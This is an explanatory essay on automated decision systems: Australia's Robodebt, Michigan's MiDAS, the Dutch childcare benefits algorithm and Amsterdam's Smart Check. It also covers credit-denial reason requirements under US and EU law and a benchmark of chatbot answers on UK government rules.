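Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office's records held only the total an employer had paid over a period, which was often entered as the whole financial year. From 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services compared these totals with what recipients had declared and told them to explain any difference. If they didn't, the software spread the total evenly over the period and treated the result as their fortnightly income, as Justice Beach (2026) describes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

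Suppose Mia earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13 while on benefit. She correctly declares no income for the benefit period. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, and averaging turns this into

13,000 / 26 = A$500 a fortnight

Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight (a simplified rule). The software calculates that the department overpaid Mia by (500 − 150) × 0.5 = A$175 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit, or A$2,275 in all. The scheme's 10% penalty brings the demand to about A$2,500, although she owes nothing.

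If the employer had entered the dates Mia actually worked, the same software would have assigned A$1,000 to each fortnight she worked and nothing to the others, and found no debt. If she had secretly earned A$500 every fortnight of the year, the annual total would still have been A$13,000. An honest claimant and a dishonest one could therefore have the same total, so it gave the department reason only to ask questions.

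Steady earnings were rare among the people the scheme covered. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, whose author wrote an expert report on the scheme, reports that among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, compared with about 5% of those on unemployment benefit and 5% to 10% of those on parenting payments. More than 80% of those with varying incomes had periods when they earned over A$200 a fortnight more or less than their average. Averaging therefore relied on an assumption of steady income that was nearly always wrong. The share of debts that were false cannot be worked out from these figures, because some people had been overpaid by a different amount.

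### From checking to demanding

The department had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt. Each year it picked the 20,000 or so files with the largest discrepancies, according to the inquiry report reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). An officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, the officer used legal powers to make the employer supply detailed pay records. The department decided whether to raise a debt only after these checks.

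Robodebt started with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Officials assumed that so many discrepancies meant a great deal of money was still owed, although earlier reviews had probably recovered most of it. The new scheme was therefore using a less reliable check on weaker cases. From September 2016 it sent out 20,000 notices a week.

The letters left out the compliance section's telephone number to push people online. Recipients had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department advised them on its website to keep payslips for six months. Some letters went to old addresses. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so officials could have foreseen that averaging would decide most cases. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online process.

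Replying was risky too. The letter asked people to confirm the employer's figure for the year, and many did because it was right, but nobody warned them that the software would then average it. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so a person in Mia's position would have struggled to see where the A$500 came from.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry under Commissioner Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the social services department's own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income might not fit the law, which requires actual fortnightly income. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and contained a false statement that the method of assessing income would not change. The failure lay in the choices of officials and ministers, and better software would not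 have prevented it.

Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but the department kept using it. An appeal could correct one person's debt without changing the rule that produced it. The Commission's 57 recommendations included setting up a system to bring significant tribunal decisions to senior officials, publishing business rules and algorithms for independent scrutiny, and halting debt recovery while a person disputes the debt.

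### What Australia has agreed to pay

According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020, the government decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. A 2021 class action settlement added A$112 million.

The Commission's inquiry then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. These supported the more serious allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The parties agreed a second settlement in 2025, and the court approved it on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$475 million more in compensation, plus up to A$13.5 million in legal costs and A$60 million to run the payments.

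People can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750, without proving any loss, if the government took money they did not owe. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment and may receive up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Services Australia expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026.

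Only people who registered by May 2026 can be paid, and about 116,000 had done so by early March. One objector told the court that the first settlement had required no registration, and that the people Robodebt hurt were unlikely to realise they needed to act. A registration rule keeps money from going to people nobody can locate, but people who lost money because they didn't answer a letter could miss out on payment for the same reason.

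### MiDAS and the finding of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used MiDAS, a US$52 million computer system, to find and punish fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). MiDAS ran on logic trees, fixed sequences of if-then rules.

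Employers reported wages quarterly, while claimants reported them weekly. MiDAS spread the quarterly figure over every week, even if the claimant had truthfully reported no income in some of them. When the two records disagreed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. Failing to return the questionnaire or giving certain answers led to a fraud finding, according to the Sixth Circuit's later appeal ruling in the same case, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

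Robodebt issued claims that people owed money, but MiDAS went further and issued findings of fraud, which requires intent. A person who misunderstands which week to report a payslip in may have been overpaid, but the mismatch is weak evidence that she meant to deceive anyone, and her failure to return a form is hardly better evidence.

The state later reviewed all unappealed fraud findings from this period. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results.

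| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these come to about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the findings. The better-known 93% figure comes from the first stage of the review, when the state reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

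Neither percentage is the share of people who were entitled to their benefits. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. It was reviewing its own work and had some reason to describe the errors this way. Even by its account, MiDAS was wrong to find that these claimants had intended fraud. This mattered to them because fraud brought penalties on top of repayment. The state fund that held penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

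Investigators did better than the computer alone, although the agency may have sent them different cases. They also made one of the computer's mistakes, which was to average wages over a quarter. A person who checks a case by the same faulty rule will often confirm the error. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim count of 6,872 reversals among cases with staff involvement, and 72% of them came from this averaging, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed.

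Appeals would not have revealed the scale of this. Claimants had resolved only 4,955 cases on appeal, about 7% of the total. The remaining reversals happened because the state, under pressure from a member of Congress and others, reviewed cases that no one had contested.

Carr (2024) recounts in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that by then many people had lost wages, tax refunds, cars or homes, and some had gone bankrupt. When claimants challenged the findings, lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence to support them. The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding $20.8 million. A class action begun in 2015, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, secured a further $20 million for about 3,000 people. The parties settled in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024.

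Michigan stopped letting the computer issue fraud findings in August 2015, but replacing its systems took much longer. MICPA's *Michigan UIA Plans MiUI Phase Two Launch for Nov. 9* (2026) gave 9 November 2026 as the planned date for moving benefit claims to a new platform.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare. Over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

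The algorithm scored applications for the risk of error or fraud and passed those with high scores to an official to check. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) found that it flagged people without Dutch nationality more often, and that it adapted to its own results with no meaningful human oversight.

A loop of this kind can make one group look riskier than another when both make mistakes at the same rate. Suppose two groups of 1,000 parents each make mistakes in 5% of applications. Officials check 200 applications from the first group and 40 from the second, and find ten mistakes in the first and two in the second. If the software counts every unchecked application as correct, the first group looks five times as risky, and officials check even more of its applications the next year. Software that divided the number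 of mistakes by the number of checks would find a rate of 5% in both groups.

The ruinous debts came from the law and from how officials and judges interpreted it. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they could not document their full share, the authority reclaimed the entire year's benefit. A parent who received €10,000 and could prove only €900 of a €1,000 contribution would have had to repay all €10,000, whereas a proportionate rule might have reclaimed about a tenth of that. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019. Officials also investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to their customers. They refused repayment plans to parents they labelled deliberate or grossly negligent offenders.

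The model and the rule needed separate remedies. Even with a perfectly accurate model, families would have gone into debt over one missing receipt. A proportionate rule would have made the debts bearable, but the model would still have selected foreigners for checks more often.

In December 2020, the government promised €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Parents with greater losses can claim more, but this requires further assessments, which have taken years. Money does little to repair some of the harms Amnesty International describes, such as evictions, divorces and lasting mental illness.

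### What silence proves

In all three countries, an agency drew a weak inference, issued it as a firm determination and left the person to disprove it. If the person did not reply or could not find the document, the agency treated that as confirmation.

Silence is evidence only if people who owe money are more likely to stay silent than people who do not. In terms of odds,

odds of a debt after silence = odds before × P(silent | owes) / P(silent | does not owe)

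Suppose 20% of the people who get a letter owe money, which is odds of 0.25. If 60% of those who owe and 60% of those who don't owe fail to reply, because they have moved house or do not understand the letter, the likelihood ratio is 1 and silence is not evidence of a debt. If the shares are instead 70% of those who owe and 55% of those who don't, silence raises the odds to 0.25 × 0.70/0.55 = 0.32, a probability of 24%. An agency that bills everyone who fails to reply would then be wrong about three times in four.

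Sending a second letter does not help much, since people who missed the first will tend to miss the next. A record from someone else, such as an employer's weekly payroll, would help far more. The Australian department could compel employers to produce payroll records, but Mia could only ask. Some recipients found that their employer had gone out of business or would not cooperate. Under Robodebt, the department shifted the work of proof to recipients, who lacked its legal powers, and counted the staff time it saved as a benefit.

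Agencies can fairly reply that claimants always carry some burden of proof. Applicants have to show that they qualify, they know their own circumstances best, and a state cannot indefinitely pay someone who ignores every letter. This is a good argument for requiring information with an application, when the payslips are at hand, but a much weaker one for making people disprove a debt from five years ago. For current recipients, an agency can also withhold only the disputed part of a payment while someone checks, and pay the arrears if the claimant was right. That still hurts people who live from one payment to the next, but it is easier to reverse than a foreclosure.

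### Smart Check in Amsterdam

In 2019, Amsterdam set out to do better and began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model to select which welfare applications to investigate. Flagged applications went to an investigator, who might ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. A flag alone did not cause an application to be rejected.

Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. The type of model let staff see how each characteristic affected a score. The city opened the system to journalists. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the first version's results.

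| First version of Smart Check | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with sound applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and harder on Dutch citizens on the last. The measures conflict because, by the investigators' labels, about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in these data merited investigation, compared with about 47% of the Dutch ones. When the underlying rates differ, an imperfect model cannot in general equalise all four measures. The labels may also be biased, since they came from earlier human decisions.

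The city chose to equalise the second measure because it believed every group should bear the same burden of needless investigation. It reweighted the cases in the training data, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Bias also returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than other applicants. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending about €500,000 on development and €35,000 on consultants.

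Part of the trouble was that Smart Check's scores were poorly calibrated for real applications. Over half the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56. In data where half the cases are positive, a calibrated score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44 = 1.27. If only 7% of real applications merit investigation, the same evidence gives odds of 1.27 × 0.07/0.93 = 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold would have fixed the excess of flags. It would not necessarily have fixed the bias, which nobody has fully explained.

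### An income tool that still runs

Amsterdam has kept a less ambitious system for the job Robodebt did badly. Residents on welfare who also have a job used to send in a form and a payslip every month. Since 2022, the city has been able to collect the income data itself from a national information service and propose how much to deduct, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's entry *Support Income Settlement Assistance (OIB)*, updated in September 2025.

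The data show what a person earned in the month the city is paying for, so the software doesn't have to estimate how a yearly total was spread. If someone starts a first job, or their income rises by more than €150 from one month to the next, an income consultant contacts them before the city makes the deduction. The consultant makes the final decision and can correct it later. About 75% of incomes go through the system, and staff discuss a difference with the recipient in about 30% of cases.

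Tests in 2021 and research up to 2024 found the data reliable and current enough to use. This is good evidence for the data source, though it is the city's own account and the entry gives no error rate for the deductions. A wrong figure close to last month's would not trigger a call, so the recipient would have to notice it on her benefit statement. But the sums are small, she hears within weeks, and she can correct the mistake without reconstructing her working life.

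### Are caseworkers any better?

Defenders of automation point out, correctly, that people make many mistakes too. More than half of Amsterdam's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, according to an official quoted by the Pulitzer Center, and the city's analysis showed that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. In Michigan, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016, after it had stopped automated fraud findings. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 85%, because it covers disputes of every kind and people often brought new facts to their hearings. The fairest comparison available is 85% for the computer alone against 44% with an investigator, which is still a terrible record for accusations of fraud.

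No published error rate exists for the manual reviews that preceded Robodebt, but the difference in volume matters whatever the rate was. If officers got 30% of their 20,000 yearly reviews wrong, they would have harmed 6,000 people. A computer that got only 10% of 866,857 cases wrong would harm about 87,000. Automation that cuts the error rate by two-thirds can still harm many more people, because it makes weak cases practical to pursue.

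Automated mistakes are at least easier to find and undo together than human ones. Australia could identify the debts that rested on averaging and cancel them all, and Michigan could pull up every fraud finding from a 22-month period. Nobody can search a database for the forms that tired caseworkers misread. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, complained that by ending the pilot Amsterdam had gone back to a process it knew to be biased. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but, as of June 2025, had postponed it several times.

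## Credit decisions and the duty to give reasons

American lenders have had to explain their refusals since the 1970s, and they must decide within a fixed time. US law therefore comes closer to requiring an accountable commitment for credit than for insurance or benefits. But a lender can give true reasons only if it knows what determined its model's answer, and researchers disagree about how to find that out.

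### From a credit record to a decision

A credit model estimates the probability of default, the chance that a borrower will fail to repay within a set period. A traditional scorecard starts by comparing how common a feature is among past borrowers who defaulted and among those who repaid. Suppose 5% of a lender's past borrowers defaulted, which is odds of 1 to 19. Joan uses most of her card limit, which is three times as common among defaulters. She also has a long record without a missed payment, which is half as common among them. If the two features are unrelated,

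odds = 1/19 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.5/19, so p = 1.5/20.5 = 7.3%

Real scorecards add the logarithms of these ratios and use regression to adjust for features that overlap. But the ratio for a feature is the same for every applicant who has it. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that someone using 85% of her credit limit gets the same value whether she has a clean fifteen-year record or a two-year record with recent late payments. Models built from many decision trees can treat those two people differently. This can make them more accurate, but card use no longer has a fixed number of points, so the lender has to work out its effect separately for each refusal.

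The lender then compares the probability with a cut-off. If it earns $800 on a loan that Joan repays and loses $5,000 on one that she doesn't, lending pays on average when

(1 − p) × 800 > p × 5,000, which gives p < 800/5,800 = 13.8%

At 7.3%, Joan gets the loan. Many lenders convert the probability into points, with more points for safer borrowers, so the cut-off becomes a minimum score.

A lender that approves the safest 70% of applicants only needs to rank them correctly, but a lender that bases its cut-off on profit needs calibrated probabilities. If its model gives a group of borrowers a 10% risk of default and 15% of them default, the lender approves them all and loses an average of $70 on each.

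Calibration matters even more for the price, because an error can change what a borrower pays even when her estimated risk is far from the cut-off. Suppose the lender adds its expected loss to the cost of each loan. A borrower with a true risk of 4% should pay $200 for that risk (0.04 × $5,000). If the model puts her risk at 8%, she pays $400. Both figures are well under the cut-off, so she gets her loan and has little reason to suspect a mistake.

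### A deadline and a statement of reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending and entitles refused applicants to reasons. The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to approve it, refuse it or make a counteroffer. An application is complete once the lender has the information it normally considers.

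If the applicant has left something out, the lender has 30 days to make a decision or send a written notice of incompleteness. The notice must specify the missing information, set a reasonable deadline and warn that the lender will stop considering the application if the applicant doesn't meet it. If the applicant replies in time, the lender must decide. The lender may refuse an application as incomplete only if it doesn't have enough information to make a decision.

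This is much stricter than how the state treated Joan when it kept asking for papers, though it leaves some room for delay. Section 1002.9 does not define a reasonable deadline or limit the number of notices. A lender that normally asks for many documents can also put off the day when an application counts as complete.

A refusal must be in writing. It must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, the lender has 30 days to reply. The reasons must be the principal ones, and "you did not reach our minimum score" is not enough. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule, adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. It also advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

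The interpretation also covers cases that a model passes to a person. If an applicant's score falls between approval and refusal and a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review. The duty can also arise before a formal application. If a lender looks at someone's details and tells her it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy, it has refused her credit and must give her notice.

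The duty to give reasons has limits. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short. The notice also doesn't give the applicant a right to appeal to the lender. If Joan asks for $8,000 and accepts an offer of $5,000, ECOA doesn't require the lender to give her reasons. The same applies if she accepts a higher price, although another federal rule generally requires a notice when a credit report leads to worse terms.

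The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds separate duties when a lender relies on a credit report. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. The lender must still give its own reasons for the decision, because these factors explain only the score. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that the FCRA notice also gives the applicant 60 days to obtain more details about the negative information. She can then dispute mistakes with the credit bureau. This is her main route to correction, but it covers only errors in the report, not in the lender's model.

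### Guidance on complex models

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to AI. Circular 2022-03 stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) stated that a lender may not tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample checklist of common reasons if it is not the real one. For example, if an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the rule. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops would probably have to name the type of shop or purchase, since "purchasing history" is too vague.

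The bureau withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). America's Credit Unions, a lenders' trade association, argued for replacing such guidance with formal rules, which lenders can comment on before they are adopted (*CFPB withdraws interpretive rules, advisory opinions, policy statements, more*). The National Consumer Law Center published advice on how consumers' lawyers could keep using the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC, 2025).

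The withdrawn circulars imposed no legal requirements of their own, and the official interpretation still requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons, even if an applicant would not see how they relate to creditworthiness. But without the circulars' worked examples, lenders and applicants have less guidance on how specific a reason must be.

In April 2026, the bureau amended Regulation B to state that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, which is liability for a practice that looks neutral but falls more heavily on one group (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on 21 July 2026 (GAO, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026). A lender must still tell an applicant if it refused her because of, say, the college she attended. But if she shows that this factor mostly excludes one ethnic group, she can no longer rely on the federal regulation unless she can also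 show that the lender meant to discriminate.

### Choosing the main reason

Suppose a scorecard has two factors and a passing score of 70. An applicant gets 30 out of 60 points for card use and 25 out of 40 for credit history. Her total is 55, so the lender refuses her. Applicants who barely passed averaged 35 points for card use and 38 for credit history.

| | Card use | Credit history | Main reason |
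|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 30 | 25 | |
| Shortfall from the maximum | 30 | 15 | Card use |
| Shortfall from the average | 5 | 13 | Credit history |

Under the official interpretation, a lender can compare the applicant with the average for people at or slightly above the passing score, or with the average for all applicants. It may use another method if the results are substantially similar. Measuring from the maximum would be hard to defend here because it reverses the order of the reasons.

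The two acceptable methods can also produce different main reasons. If the averages among all applicants are 45 for card use and 36 for credit history, the shortfalls are 15 and 11, and card use becomes the main reason again. A lender with only two factors can list both, but when there are 30 factors and room for four reasons, the choice of method can determine whether the applicant hears about a particular factor.

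Newer models don't assign each feature a fixed number of points that can be subtracted. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes comparing the refused applicant with a reference point that the model would accept, then dividing the difference in default risk among the features. Suppose the model gives the accepted reference a risk of 4% and an applicant with high card use and a missed payment a risk of 20%. High card use alone would raise the reference's risk to 8%, and a missed payment alone would raise it to 12%.

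If card use changes first, it adds 4 points and the missed payment adds the other 12. If the missed payment changes first, each adds 8. A Shapley value is a factor's average contribution over all possible orders, so card use accounts for (4 + 8)/2 = 6 points and the missed payment for (12 + 8)/2 = 10. Together they make up the whole 16-point difference, and the missed payment is the main reason. The lender still has to choose the reference from which this difference is measured.

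In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, the main reason for refusing an applicant depended on which passing applicants she was compared with. She had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her available credit. When she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had just passed, the largest factor was her delinquency. When she was compared with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like hers, and who used 27% of their credit on average, the largest factor was her credit use. Her record and the model were the same in both comparisons. Each reason is accurate for its own comparison, but the second may be more useful to her because she can pay down a balance but cannot erase a delinquency.

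### When explanation methods disagree

The type of model can also change the reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models across 24 datasets. Tree-based and linear models gave systematically different weight to the same features even when their predictions were identical. The pattern held for two popular explanation tools, SHAP and LIME. A lender could therefore replace its scorecard with another type of model, refuse the same people and start giving them different reasons. Both sets of reasons can be accurate, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways, but an applicant should not read them as facts about what makes her a risky borrower.

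Checking whether a reason is accurate is also hard. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that standard tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the features the explanation names and checks whether the model gives the same answer. Another deletes those features and checks whether the answer changes.

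Suppose a missed payment appears in both the credit report and the lender's own files, and either entry is enough for a refusal. An explanation that names only the credit report passes the first test, because that entry alone leads to a refusal, but fails the second, because the model still refuses the applicant without it. The second result matters if the applicant plans to have the credit report corrected, since the correction would not get her the loan.

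Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation should guide the choice of test. They apply this to a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing reasons and find that the legal setting supports some of the procedure's choices and leaves others open. Lenders therefore have some freedom to favour reasons that applicants are unlikely to contest. A regulator could reduce this freedom by making each lender fix its method and comparison group in advance, though applicants would still get different reasons from different lenders.

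### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to meaningful information about the logic of such a decision.

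In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice had to determine who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another refuses the loan. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had given a refused applicant her score and a general outline of its method. It withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lenders made the decisions, much as UnitedHealth argues that its prediction tool only guides staff. The referring German court had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

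The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the lender would have to explain a score without knowing how it was calculated, and the bureau that calculated it would have no duty to explain it. But if the lender treats the score as one minor factor among many, Article 22 may not apply to the bureau, and an applicant will find it hard to know how much weight the lender gave the score.

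*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025) concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests.

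Telling an applicant what would have changed the result can be more useful than listing the main reasons for it. The applicant with 55 points needs 15 more to pass. Measured against applicants who just passed, the main reason for her refusal is credit history, but to reach 70 through history alone she would need a perfect 40 for it, which could take years. She could also reach 70 by raising her card-use points from 30 to 45, perhaps by paying down her balance. US law requires the lender to give her the reasons but not this advice, while the EU ruling suggests the advice as one way to comply. However, a refused US applicant gets her reasons, or notice of her right to them, even if she didn't know she had that right.

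### When lenders give false reasons

Some inaccurate notices have nothing to do with complex models. In November 2023, the CFPB penalised Citibank over its treatment of credit card applicants whom staff had identified as Armenian American. The bureau alleged that the bank had refused people because of their national origin and given them other reasons, according to *Accuracy of Adverse Action Notices*, an article from the compliance software company Asurity. Internal messages showed that employees had used pretexts. Better explanation software would not have stopped them, because they knew the real reason and hid it. Asurity also reports that, in a 2021 lawsuit, the bureau accused an online lender of misstating the principal reasons in nearly 72,000 notices.

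States can also act. In a July 2025 settlement with Massachusetts, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million, test its models and keep records of how it uses them. The state's attorney general alleged that one of the lender's models put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, and that the company had failed to give refused applicants accurate reasons. Earnest denied wrongdoing. Since the federal change of July 2026, a case about the college factor's effect on Black and Hispanic applicants would have to rest mainly on state law.

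### Whether reasons help applicants

Reasons can help people find errors in their credit reports, and these errors are common enough to matter. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports with help from researchers. About one in five got a correction after disputing an error, and about one in 20 got a correction large enough that they might get better loan terms. The study shows how many people could benefit from checking, but it didn't measure how many refused applicants check because of a notice, and most of them would have no researcher to help.

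A notice also exposes some errors better than others. If it lists "delinquent credit obligations" and Joan has never missed a payment, she knows what to look for. But if the lender's model overestimates her risk because its data included few people with her pattern of income, the listed reason, "income", looks fair and she has nothing to dispute.

There is less evidence that reasons help people obtain credit later. Regulation B would make this easy to test, since a lender can lawfully send either the reasons or a notice of the right to ask for them. A lender could assign the two at random and follow the applicants' credit records to measure whether those who got reasons corrected more errors or borrowed sooner.

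Lenders have reasonable objections to giving more detail. A competitor could learn about a model by collecting many explanations, and applicants could game it. For example, an applicant could improve her score by moving her card balance to an account the lender cannot see, without becoming a safer borrower as she would by paying off the card and keeping it paid off. The duty may also push lenders towards simpler models, and if these are less accurate, some creditworthy people will be refused or overcharged. These are better arguments against publishing exact weights than against naming the factors. A lender that cannot identify the factors behind a refusal will also struggle to notice when its model has used bad data.

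Colorado is about to require more than federal law does. National Law Review (2026) reports that the state's new law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to tell customers when they use AI in decisions that affect them, show them all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state has also adopted rules that extend its definition of financial services to those two activities. As introduced, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) would also let a refused applicant ask for reconsideration by a trained person with the authority to overturn the decision. A lender's ECOA notice could replace a separate state notice only if it also met the state's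 requirements.

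## Chatbot guidance and who bears its errors

A lender that refuses Joan must give her reasons, and an insurer that refuses her must consider an appeal. If she acts on a chatbot's mistaken answer, she usually gets neither, because the answer was only guidance. Governments are giving more of their guidance through chatbots. Washenko (2026), in *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*, reports that the US administration wants America.gov, launched on 29 September 2026, to be the main portal for federal services. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources and answers questions about benefits and eligibility, but cannot yet file an application, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026), a doctor asked it 37 health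 questions and got both right and wrong answers. There is more evidence on accuracy from Britain.

### What models know about the rules

In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on questions about UK government rules. Another language model wrote 22,066 pairs of questions and reference answers from 2,781 pages of the government's website, GOV.UK, covering benefits, tax, immigration and other subjects. Each question is written in the voice of an invented person of a given age, income and education, and imitates the way people ask for advice on forums such as Reddit. The results cover 7,355 of the questions for most models and a sample of 500 for others, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and o3.

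To score an answer, a small language model split it into separate claims and checked each one against the facts in the reference answer. If the reference contains K facts, and s of the answer's n claims have support in it,

precision = s/n and recall = min(s/K, 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference has 10 facts and an answer makes 12 claims, 9 of them supported. The answer's precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.9 and its score is 0.82.

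Without example answers to imitate, the models' average scores ranged from 0.745 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 to 0.873 for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku. Scores also varied widely from question to question. OpenAI's o3 had a median of 0.96 but an average of only 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.33. A model would produce roughly these figures if 85% of its answers scored 0.96 and the other 15% scored zero. Someone who asks a single question cannot tell which kind of answer she has received.

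The models abstained on between 0% and 1.37% of questions. Giving them three example answers raised the highest rate only to 1.58%. The software that detected abstentions also wrongly flagged about 0.67% of valid answers, so most of these rates are hard to distinguish from zero. Majithia and colleagues counted an answer with a disclaimer as an answer, so their figures do not measure how often models hedge. They do show that models seldom refuse to answer, which is expected when most tests reward guessing.

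The reference answers are a weak point. A model wrote them, three people checked a sample of 100, and the researchers had adjusted the instructions so that the answers would not send people to other authorities unnecessarily. That adjustment makes facts easier to score, but a model that rightly tells someone to ask her local council could lose points for it.

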